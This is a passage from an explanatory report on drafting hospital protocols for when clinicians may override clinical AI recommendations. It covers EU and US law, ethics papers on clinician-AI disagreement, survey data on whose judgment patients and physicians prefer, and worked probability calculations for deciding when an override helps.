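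Device law may change again before 2028. One option in the Omnibus negotiations was to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act would mostly have reached them through device law. Lawmakers kept them in Section A, so the Act's requirements still apply directly, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* from Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). That reform is still in progress, and the European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position by early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported.

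The Omnibus also lets the Commission trim duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where device law already covers them to an equal or higher standard. That range includes Article 14, which requires providers to design for overrides, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers. The provider's duty could therefore become narrower while the hospital's stays the same, so a protocol should be based more on Article 26 than on Article 14.

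Article 4, which already applies, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, so a hospital no longer has to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. But Dennstädt and colleagues argue that clinicians can't effectively override a system without understanding what it can do and how it goes wrong. A hospital that did only what Article 4 now requires could easily have overseers who don't meet the requirements of Article 26.

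### Decisions made without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus leaves its limits on automated decisions unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When a decision uses health data, as nearly every clinical decision does, these exceptions apply only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the hospital must also have safeguards in place.

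Most AI recommendations seem to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician makes the decision, though European data protection authorities have advised that a token human step does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

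It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to hospitals, since a bank's refusal and a ward's discharge decision differ in many ways. But if staff follow an AI discharge score in 99 cases out of 100, and overriding it requires three signatures, a patient could plausibly argue that the score made the decision. A low override rate could then be a legal problem for the hospital as well as a clinical one, and the best defence would be evidence that staff had assessed the patient each time.

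The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so the drafting group should work from the existing text and ask the lawyer to watch for changes.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law has no general equivalent of Article 14. The closest federal rule defines which software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains where it draws the line in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes two resulting categories, "non-device" software that the FDA does not regulate and "device" software that it does.

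Software must meet four criteria to stay out of regulation. The fourth, which matters most for overrides, is that the maker must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. To meet this criterion, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the maker should state the intended use and users, describe the inputs and their quality, and explain the methods, validation and limitations in plain language. The output should also include enough information about the individual patient for a clinician to check it.

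Software may fail the FDA's fourth criterion if it is meant for time-critical decisions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington adds that the agency has not defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert that calls for fluids within minutes would probably count, while a score that estimates a patient's risk of readmission next month probably would not. The FDA will also consider the level of automation, according to a second analysis in the National Law Review.

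The FDA previously required non-device software to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now says it will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That is sensible when there is only one reasonable treatment. But a clinician who sees one option has to think of the alternatives unaided, and a tired clinician may not. If a tool shows a single option, the protocol's training cases should include some in which the right answer is missing from the screen.

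None of this gives a nurse or physician a right to override anything. The guidance tells software makers how the FDA reads the law, and it does not bind hospitals. But a drafting group can use it to ask the supplier which category the tool is in and why, and can use the list of information above as a checklist. If the supplier can't say how the model was validated, clinicians have little basis for deciding whether to trust it over their own examination.

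### Other American rules, accreditors and professional bodies

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act does bind hospitals directly. It prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every US hospital. Regulations issued in 2024 apply this to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulations' extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left in place the duty to examine tools for other kinds of discrimination. The lawyer should confirm the regulations' current wording before the group relies on it.

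Many clinical risk scores use age, so many need this review. The regulations do not require hospitals to remove age from a score, and removing it would often make the score worse. They do not mention a bedside override procedure either, but they still affect the protocol in two ways. First, if the hospital learns that a tool underestimates risk in one group of patients, the protocol should include that failure among the grounds for overriding. Second, the overrides themselves can discriminate, for example if staff dismiss pain-related alerts more often for Black patients than for white ones. The hospital will only find this by comparing override rates between groups.

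State laws that require a human to make the decision mostly concern insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when they review claims, but only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, likewise require a physician or other suitable professional to review such denials. A hospital that also runs a health plan must follow these rules on the insurance side, but they do not cover what happens when a nurse on the ward disagrees with an alert.

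A few states regulate the use of AI in patient care itself. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their licence, review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. These laws put a person in charge but don't protect that person from an employer who dislikes the decision. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have addressed that problem there.

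Accreditors have asked for less. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance on responsible AI use. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. They don't include a procedure for disagreeing with a tool. The element on safety events is the most useful for overrides, because it gives the hospital a way to report cases in which staff followed a wrong recommendation. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital should ask its accreditor whether any of the guidance has since become a standard.

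Professional and international bodies take the strongest positions on who should have the final say, but they have the least power to enforce them. The World Health Organization said in its 2021 guidance on AI ethics that humans should stay in control of medical decisions. The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of physicians, adopted a statement in 2025 calling for a "physician in the loop" with ultimate responsibility for clinical decisions. The drafting group has to debate the difference between "humans" and "physician". Under the WHO's wording, Melissa Beebe, the nurse in Sacramento, could have rejected the sepsis alert, but under the WMA's, her hospital could reasonably have told her to call a doctor. An association of physicians has an interest in the WMA's wording, though physicians also carry much of the responsibility when a diagnosis is wrong.

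### Whether a legal right to override is enough

The Sacramento case gives good reason to think a protocol may be necessary even where the law already lets clinicians override AI. If the hospital described its own rule correctly, Beebe had the right to override the alert but did not use it, because she did not believe she had it.

Even a clinician who knows the rule needs time to apply it. The sepsis model described earlier flags 181 of every 1,000 hospital stays. If each flagged stay brings one alert and a proper look at the patient takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 30 hours checking alerts, 26 of them on patients without sepsis. That is manageable across 1,000 stays, but much less so when three alerts arrive within 15 minutes and the nurse has five other patients. If a protocol requires a considered decision, it must specify who covers for the nurse during those ten minutes. The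 FDA is cautious about time-critical software for the same reason, since a clinician may have no time to review the basis of a recommendation even if it is on the screen.

A clinician needs information about both the patient and the tool. In Nevada, Hart could see the dialysis catheter, and that was enough to object to the fluids. Beebe knew about the leukemia, but to be confident that the alert was wrong she also had to know that the algorithm had not accounted for it. Clinicians often lack that knowledge of the tool. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". The expert adds that people can be poor judges of an AI's output, partly because it isn't always clear how the model reached it.

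Authority is the easiest of the three to document and perhaps the hardest to create. Organisations asked to prove human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart would have shown that the Nevada emergency department had a charge nurse and a physician, but not whether Hart could refuse the charge nurse's instruction. Their dispute ended because a physician happened to overhear it.

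So the legal right to override is necessary but does very little alone. The drafting group can check this by recording, for each of the ten or so cases it collects in week 4, how many minutes the clinician had, what the clinician could see about why the tool produced its output, and who could have stopped the override. If the clinician had two minutes, no explanation and a supervisor who disagreed, a "staff may override" clause would not have changed what happened. The hospital would also need to change the staffing, the screen or the chain of command.

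### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Demands" includes what the voluntary documents recommend.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it demands of an override protocol | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (devices: from 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI | Nothing directly; the system must let assigned overseers disregard, override or reverse outputs and stop it | Who the overseers are; whether "stop" covers one patient or a ward |
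| AI Act, Article 26 (same date) | Hospitals as deployers | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; a route to rapid suspension; logs for six months | Which profession decides; grounds; how staff record reasons |
| AI Act, Article 4 (in force) | Providers and hospitals | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Content and level of training |
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Hospitals that handle personal data under EU law | A real human decision where effects are significant, unless an exception applies | How much reliance on a score turns it into the decision |
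| FDA guidance on decision support (January 2026) | Nobody directly; it explains device law to software makers | Nothing; its list of information is a useful checklist | Who may override; what "time-critical" means |
| Section 1557 regulations (tool review since May 2025) | Hospitals that receive federal money | No discrimination through tools; reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk | Whether overriding is one of the remedies; how to compare override rates |
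| California SB 1120 (in force) | Health insurers | Nothing for hospital care; a licensed professional must make adverse medical-necessity decisions | Disagreements at the bedside |
| Texas SB 1188 (in force) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | Review of AI-created records; disclosure to patients | Grounds for overriding; protection from discipline |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (2025) | Nobody; voluntary | Governance, monitoring, event reporting and training that the protocol can plug into | The whole bedside procedure |
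| World Medical Association statement (2025) | Nobody; a professional standard | A physician with ultimate responsibility | What a nurse may refuse before a physician arrives |

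## Choosing whose judgment prevails in a disagreement

Most of the laws and guidelines above put a person in charge of the decision but don't specify what that person should do when they disagree with the AI's recommendation. Ethicists have proposed three general rules: deferring to the AI, overruling it, or asking another clinician. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares the three and finds that none works as a general rule. In the paper, "disagreement" means only that the AI's output differs from what the clinician would do.

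They test the rules on an invented patient, a 75-year-old who comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A fictional AI system, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Up to 30% of patients with untreated lung clots die, but clots as small as this one may not need treatment, and blood thinners could cause another bleed. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question.

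### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

The best argument for deferring to an AI system is its accuracy. If the system makes fewer errors than the clinician on a given kind of decision, a clinician who routinely overrides it will make care worse on average. Pozzi and colleagues cite the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a physician's duty to follow the best evidence means agreeing with a superior system, but who worry about what this would do to patient-centred care. Grote and Berens make a milder case. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They consider it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts.

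But accuracy is an average over many patients, and the clinician may know something about this patient that the system doesn't. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that the patient is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues also think that many claims of AI outperforming doctors are inflated. That objection gets weaker as systems improve, but missing information can mislead even a very accurate system.

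The main argument for letting clinicians overrule the AI is that someone has to explain the decision to the patient and answer for it, and software can't do either. Overruling is also quick and lets a clinician stop an obvious error before it reaches the patient.

The power to overrule an AI comes with no guidance on when to use it. A research review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. In a mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists were wrong in 70% of their disagreements with the AI, though the disagreements may have clustered on difficult images. Pozzi and colleagues had to go outside medicine for an example of harm. In 2015 a human overruled a computerised safety system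 on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, and the crash seriously injured five people. They say researchers have largely neglected cases in which a clinician harmed a patient by overruling a correct AI. Such cases may not be rare, since a hospital that never reviews its overrides would not find them.

If Dr. Parker asks for a second human opinion, the colleague can give reasons and respond to them, so somebody is more likely to be able to explain the decision. Asking a colleague takes time, which a patient with a dangerous clot may not have, although it can be quick, as when the physician in Nevada ordered dopamine. The colleague might also recommend a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving Dr. Parker with three recommendations to choose from.

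Dr. Parker could also compromise by giving a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues don't regard this as overruling the AI, since its recommendation changed her plan. An override protocol should probably still count it as an override, because a short course is a materially different treatment and reviewers would want to know about it.

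### Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021) give the most detailed version of the second-opinion approach in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They consider systems that can form a complete diagnosis, not ones that only supply extra information. Their "rule of disagreement" works as follows.

1. The physician in charge makes a diagnosis without first consulting the AI.
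2. The AI system produces its own diagnosis.
3. If the two agree, and the AI's confidence is high enough, the physician treats the output as confirmation and goes ahead.
4. If they conflict, the physician asks another physician for an opinion.
5. The two physicians exchange reasons. The physician in charge then settles on a diagnosis and remains responsible for it.

The rule depends on a difference between colleagues and software. Two physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning, and either may change their mind. Kempt and Nagel doubt that AI can do this, even with tools that show which features influenced its output, because the physician still has to interpret those features as reasons. They compare the situation to a physician consulting a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before they can discuss it. They think the physician should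 not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

A drafting group adopting this rule would have to fill several gaps. The rule applies when the AI "contradicts" the physician, but elsewhere Kempt and Nagel describe the trigger as an output that deviates too far from the physician's opinion. For a risk score, the hospital would have to decide how large a deviation triggers the rule. The rule also gives nurses no role, since only licensed physicians count as equals in a diagnostic dispute. And if the two physicians still disagree after talking, the physician in charge decides, so that physician can still overrule, only more slowly. That may still be an improvement, because the physician has had to defend the decision to someone.

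Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule removes some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They would also relax it where no doctor is available, because an imperfect diagnosis may be better than none.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the third step. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who treats the AI's output as confirmation therefore needs to justify doing so as much as one who rejects it. Jongsma and Sand argue that a second physician would then have to look at every case, which would make diagnosis slower than it was before AI. They see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule. They also wrote the 2026 paper, with Pozzi, so the two critiques are not independent.

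Agreement between the physician and the AI can mislead, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs a second physician. The value of an agreement depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and the physician and the AI each misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Conflicts needing a second opinion | Share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong |
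|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are unrelated | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| Half of their errors fall on the same patients | 850 | 50 | 100 | 5.6% |
| The physician copies the AI | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Agreement between the physician and the AI is strong evidence that the diagnosis is right when their errors are unrelated. If the physician copies the AI, their agreement adds no evidence, yet the rule never triggers a second opinion because the two never disagree. How rarely a hospital has to call a second physician is therefore a poor measure of the rule, since calls are rarest when physicians copy the AI and the rule is failing.

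In a short companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel predict that some physicians will run the software first and fit their own diagnosis to its output. They suggest two remedies, professional ethics and software that is "merely reactive". Software that shows its diagnosis only after the physician has entered one is probably the better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the physician's self-discipline. It won't work for alerts, which appear without anyone asking for them.

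A hospital could also send a random 5% of agreed cases to a second physician. In the middle row of the table, this would add 45 opinions to the 100 that the rule already requires, for a total of 145, compared with 1,000 if every case needed one. It would catch only two or three of the 50 shared errors, so the hospital would mainly use the sample to estimate how often agreement is wrong.

### Whether the physician has to prove the AI wrong

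Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, sort conflicts by their cause. They imagine a physician using an AI system to assess three patients for breast cancer. The first conflict comes from a mistake, because the physician has written down the wrong treatment history. The second comes from a malfunction, because the software has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who feels well. In the third, the physician finds no cancer and the AI reports early-stage cancer, but neither has made an evident error. Only the third conflict is a real disagreement. In the other two, the side that made no error should prevail.

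This suggests that a clinician should look for wrong or missing data before calling anyone, since the check may take a minute and could resolve the disagreement. But the clinician doesn't know at the start which kind of conflict it is. A physician who has misread a chart feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly, so the check has to include the physician's own notes as well as the AI's inputs.

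Kempt and colleagues argue that a physician can meaningfully disagree with a system only if the physician can understand how it could have reached its result and can see that result as at least reasonable. This is a sensible condition for a discussion but a poor test of whether to take a warning seriously, because a system that nobody can interpret may still be right. Pozzi and colleagues add that explanations sometimes give users a false sense of justification. They suggest that evidence of a system's reliability can help clinicians where an explanation can't.

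Kempt and colleagues also worry about the burden of proof. Once an AI system has made a recommendation, a physician who disagrees is under pressure to justify the decision and can't argue with the system or hold it responsible, while a physician who agrees faces no such pressure. Kempt and colleagues expect this to make physicians reluctant to propose rare diagnoses, which are riskier to defend, and more inclined to let the system give its recommendation first. That would waste much of the physicians' expertise.

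Kempt and colleagues argue that a physician should have a "prerogative to be wrong", so that the final decision stays with the physician even when the AI later turns out to have been right. The physician must still have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis, just as with a colleague's second opinion. Kempt and colleagues are not entirely consistent. They set out to avoid shifting the burden of justification onto physicians, then accept that their argument does shift it, though on ethical grounds rather than because the AI is the better judge. They also suggest that physicians who agreed with a wrong AI deserve less blame. That may be fair to the individual, but it gives physicians who worry about blame a reason to agree with the AI.

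The simplest correction, in the spirit of Jongsma and Sand's reply, is to ask physicians for a one-line reason when they follow a high-stakes recommendation as well as when they override it.

### Sorting disagreements before choosing a rule

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules rest on a mistaken assumption, that every disagreement needs resolving and that the party with more authority should resolve it. They draw on a philosophical definition under which accepting someone's authority means setting aside other evidence. In their view, neither an AI system nor a physician deserves that much deference. They argue that the right response depends on whether the disagreement is over which evidence to use, how much weight to give it, which treatment to choose or what matters to the patient.

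The table below turns these distinctions into four types that a clinician could use on a ward. The values example comes from *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, which notes that most algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, while some patients would prefer less pain.

| Disagreement over | Example | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The AI has not taken account of a patient's leukemia | Check the fact. If the AI lacked something important, the clinician overrules it; if the clinician did, the clinician reconsiders |
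| What the data mean | A physician and an AI system read the same mammogram differently | A second opinion. If there is no time for one, deferring is reasonable only if the hospital has tested the tool on similar patients |
| Options | Both find the clot, but they differ on blood thinners | The clinician decides after considering intermediate options, with a second opinion if the treatment is hard to reverse |
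| The patient's values | The AI recommends the treatment that prolongs life most, and the patient wants less pain | The patient chooses among the medically acceptable options |

Patients also have a part in the other rows. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that clinicians should treat patients as partners in interpreting an AI's output, rather than only as people with preferences. The patient in the embolism case knows what happened the last time they took blood thinners, which is evidence about the risk as well as a reason for their reluctance.

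Kusterbeck describes several hypothetical cases from Vanderbilt, two of which are good tests of the table. In one, an AI tool recommends an uncommon chemotherapy regimen for a patient with advanced cancer who wants to live for a specific length of time, and the oncologist can't tell why. This is a disagreement over options. The oncologist should look for evidence for the regimen that doesn't depend on the AI, and offer the regimen to the patient only if they find some. In the other case, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis and the AI's output agrees with one of them. Collins asks whether the AI should break the tie or count as one more piece of data. It should count as data, and carry rather little weight if the physician it agrees with had already seen its output.

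Even in an invented case, it can be hard to tell whether a disagreement is over facts or options. Pozzi and colleagues give their patient a history of bleeding and kidney disease, but later describe the patient as "otherwise healthy" and have the AI compare the patient with other healthy patients. If the system ignored the bleeding, the disagreement is over facts and Dr. Parker can overrule the system straight away. If it took the bleeding into account and still recommended the full dose, the disagreement is over options and she should think harder about the short course. She may not be able to find out which is true because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, the more kinds of data a system uses, the harder it is to see how much weight it gave each.

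A protocol needs a default for clinicians who can't tell what kind of disagreement they have. The safest default is probably to treat it as a disagreement over what the data mean, ask for a second opinion, and meanwhile choose whichever step is easiest to reverse. If the second opinion doesn't arrive in time, the clinician at the bedside should decide.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be undesirable. This is a good argument against a protocol that always favors the same party, but a much weaker one against a protocol that specifies what staff should check, whom they should call and who decides when time runs out. Hospitals without a protocol usually settle disagreements by seniority.

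### A suicide-risk warning

The choice of rule matters most when both possible errors are serious. In the third Vanderbilt case, an AI tool rates a patient at high risk of suicide and recommends a psychiatric hold, which would keep the patient in hospital even against their will. The patient's primary care physician disagrees. Under hospital policy, the physician is responsible for the decision, and they worry about liability if they don't follow the recommendation.

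If the physician defers, the hospital holds the patient. A good reason to defer is that a tool that uses years of records might pick up a danger the patient hides during a short appointment. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018), in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, note that suicide risk is hard to identify partly because patients under-report their symptoms. But a hold takes away a person's liberty and may discourage them from talking honestly to a doctor again. Suicide is also much rarer than sepsis, so with the same sensitivity and specificity as the sepsis model described earlier, far fewer than one in eight warnings would be correct.

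Under the overruling rule, the physician's assessment decides, and the patient probably goes home with a safety plan and a follow-up appointment. This is the hospital's official policy, but fear of liability could easily lead the physician to defer to the AI instead. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, warn that some clinicians may feel obliged to match their judgments to an AI's output, which would affect patients' treatment and rights. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* raised almost the same scenario, and one psychiatrist expected the doctor to be at fault if the doctor trusted the machine and the patient died. Physicians may therefore expect blame whichever way they decide, but a death after an ignored warning is likely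 to look worse than an unnecessary hold.

Under a second-opinion rule, a psychiatrist assesses the patient. If the psychiatrist also thinks a hold is unnecessary, the patient goes home, and the physician can defend the decision much better if someone later complains. If the psychiatrist thinks the patient is in danger, the physician hears the reasons from someone they can question. Staff have to keep the patient safe until the assessment. At a rural clinic at night, the nearest psychiatrist may be hours away and the wait could become a hold that nobody formally ordered, so the protocol should allow assessment by video.

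The second-opinion rule has a serious gap here. If the physician had agreed with the AI, Kempt and Nagel's version would have required no second opinion, and the patient could have lost their liberty based on one physician and a piece of software. Jongsma and Sand's objection is strongest in this case. A hold needs a second clinician at least as much when the physician and the AI agree as when they disagree.

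Sorting the disagreement first gives different answers depending on details that the case leaves out. Suppose the tool counted an old overdose as self-harm, but the patient had accidentally taken a double dose of medicine. The physician can confirm this and overrule the warning if nothing else in the record is worrying. If the physician is working from the same facts as the tool but finds the patient's denial convincing, the disagreement is over what the data mean, and the psychiatrist should see the patient. Or the physician may accept that the risk is high but believe that daily contact and a relative at home would protect the patient better than a hold. That is a disagreement over options, which is easy to miss because the tool combines a risk rating with a recommended action, and a clinician can accept the rating but reject the action.

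For the fourth type, values, the patient's refusal would normally decide the matter, but a psychiatric hold exists for situations in which the law allows clinicians to override it. The patient's wishes still count when the clinician chooses among less restrictive options.

For this kind of tool, a drafting group would do best to require that a mental health clinician promptly assess any patient with a high score, and that no one order a hold based on the score alone.

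### What patients, students and physicians prefer

Researchers have asked patients, medical students and physicians whose judgment should prevail. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, gave questionnaires to patients waiting for CT or MRI scans at a hospital in Cologne between February and May 2020. Of 515 questionnaires, 229 came back complete, and most of the respondents had had cancer. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed new medical students at two universities in Munich in October 2019, and 844 of 918 took part. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* asked physicians the question twice, first supposing that AI and physicians were equally accurate and then that the AI was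 more accurate.

| Respondents | Disagreement | Follow the physician | Follow the AI | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 patients | Diagnosis; accuracy not specified | 66.8% | 2.6% | 24.5% undecided, 6.1% no answer |
| 844 medical students | Treatment; a well-tested, accurate AI | 82.5% | 8.4% | 30.5% would let the patient choose |
| 162 physicians | Equal accuracy | 44% | 1% | 53% would request a third opinion |
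| 160 physicians | AI more accurate | 18% | 11% | 68% would request a third opinion |

The students rated each statement separately, so their figures add up to more than 100%. Lennartz and colleagues also report that 96.2% of patients preferred the physician, but that figure excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer. Nearly a quarter of the patients did not know what should happen, which is reasonable given that the question included no information about how good the AI is.

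The physicians' answers are the most informative because the question changed only the AI's accuracy. When the AI was more accurate, support for the physician fell from 44% to 18%, but most of those who changed their answer wanted another opinion rather than the AI's. Most of the respondents had graduated more than 20 years earlier, so younger doctors may well answer differently.

Patients seem to care about what is at stake as well as who is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* asked patients whether they would have a suspicious mole removed or biopsied if the physician and the AI disagreed. If the AI was proven to be more accurate, 91% would agree to the procedure when only the AI recommended it, and 80% when only the physician did. If the two were equally accurate, the figures were 85% and 89%. With at least 80% agreeing in every case, these patients were mostly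 choosing the cautious option, whoever recommended it. That works for a mole, where the procedure is minor and a missed cancer can be fatal, but it helps little with blood thinners or a psychiatric hold, where both choices carry serious risks.

Smaller studies help explain the numbers. In focus groups for *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but one participant wanted AI to be only a tool used by an experienced physician. In focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, comments included a wish for the doctor to have the final say and a question about what information the AI used.

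A disagreement can also damage patients' trust. In a project on diabetes and obstetrics, a panel of patients reviewed six fictional consultations in which a clinician used AI. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, panel members said they would not know which to believe and would lose confidence in both. They also expected the clinician to get the blame if things went badly, especially after rejecting the AI's suggestion.

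These preferences can't settle which rule a hospital should adopt. The German surveys took place in 2019 and 2020, before most people had used a capable AI system, and the students were in their first days of medical school. More importantly, majority support for the physician isn't evidence that the physician is more often right. Respondents who wanted the doctor to have the final say were also not asked when the doctor should override the AI, which a protocol has to specify.

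Preferences are a better guide to how clinicians should talk about a disagreement. If a hospital responds to the panel's reaction by keeping conflicts from patients, a patient who later finds the AI's recommendation in their records is likely to trust the hospital even less. Pozzi and colleagues argue that Dr. Parker should tell her patient about the clot, which both she and the AI identified, even though she wouldn't treat it with drugs. She could add that the software recommended blood thinners but that she is more worried about another bleed, and ask which risk worries the patient more.

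## Using accuracy data to decide when overriding helps

When a clinician and an AI system read the same data differently, a hospital can estimate which is more likely to be right. It needs to know how accurate the tool is on its own patients, how accurate its clinicians are without the tool, and how common the condition is. The drafting group should do the calculation in advance and give staff only the result, because staff won't do it while a patient is deteriorating.

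### The chance that the patient is ill

Let q be the prevalence of the condition, a the accuracy of the AI and c the accuracy of the clinician. Suppose each is equally good at recognising ill and well patients, so the AI's sensitivity and specificity both equal a, and the clinician's both equal c. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the clinician is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

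If the AI's output is "ill" and the clinician's opinion is "well", there are two possibilities. The patient may be ill and the clinician has missed it, which has probability q·a(1−c). Or the patient may be well and the AI has raised a false alarm, which has probability (1−q)(1−a)c. The chance that the patient is ill is therefore:

q·a(1−c) / [q·a(1−c) + (1−q)(1−a)c]

The table applies this to an AI that is right 90% of the time and a clinician who is right 80% of the time.

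| Per 1,000 patients | Unit where 50% are ill | Unit where 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the AI flags and the clinician misses | 90 | 18 |
| Well patients whom the AI flags and the clinician clears | 40 | 72 |
| All disagreements of this kind | 130 | 90 |
| Share who are ill | 69% | 20% |

The clinician's accuracy is the same in both units, and so is the AI's, but when they disagree in this way, the AI is probably right in the first unit and probably wrong in the second. A policy of siding with the more accurate party would favour the AI in both units, and in the second it would be wrong in four out of five of these disagreements.

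Tools are often less accurate for some groups of patients. If this AI were right only 70% of the time for patients with leukemia, for example, the chance of illness would fall to 37% in the first unit and 6% in the second. Melissa Beebe raised this kind of objection to the sepsis alert in Sacramento.

### From a probability to a decision

A 20% chance of illness may still be high enough to justify treatment. Let p be the chance that a patient is ill, B the benefit of treating a patient who is ill, and H the harm of treating one who is well. Treatment does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1−p)H, or equivalently, when p is greater than H/(H+B). If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%.

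| AI's accuracy | Prevalence | Chance of illness when the AI flags and the clinician disagrees | Better decision at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 69% | Treat |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | Do not treat |
| 70% | 50% | 37% | Treat |
| 70% | 10% | 6% | Do not treat |

In the third row, the AI is less accurate than the clinician and is probably wrong about this patient, but treating is still the better choice because a missed illness is three times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. A protocol based only on who is more likely to be right would lead to the wrong decision in this case.

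In each pair of rows, the better decision depends on prevalence. It changes at a prevalence of about 13% with the 90% AI and about 36% with the 70% AI.

The group should also work out the opposite case, in which the clinician suspects illness and the AI does not. With the 90% AI, the chance of illness is then 31% in the high-prevalence unit and 5% in the low-prevalence unit. Staff could remember that a warning from either the clinician or the AI is enough to justify treatment in the high-prevalence unit, but not in the low-prevalence unit. There, the chance of illness rises to 80% if both suspect it.

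Someone has to judge B and H, because validation data don't show how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed illness. This judgment is the part of the calculation where the ethicist and the patient members have most to contribute. A former patient who spent a week recovering from a drug they didn't need may well set H higher than the physicians do.

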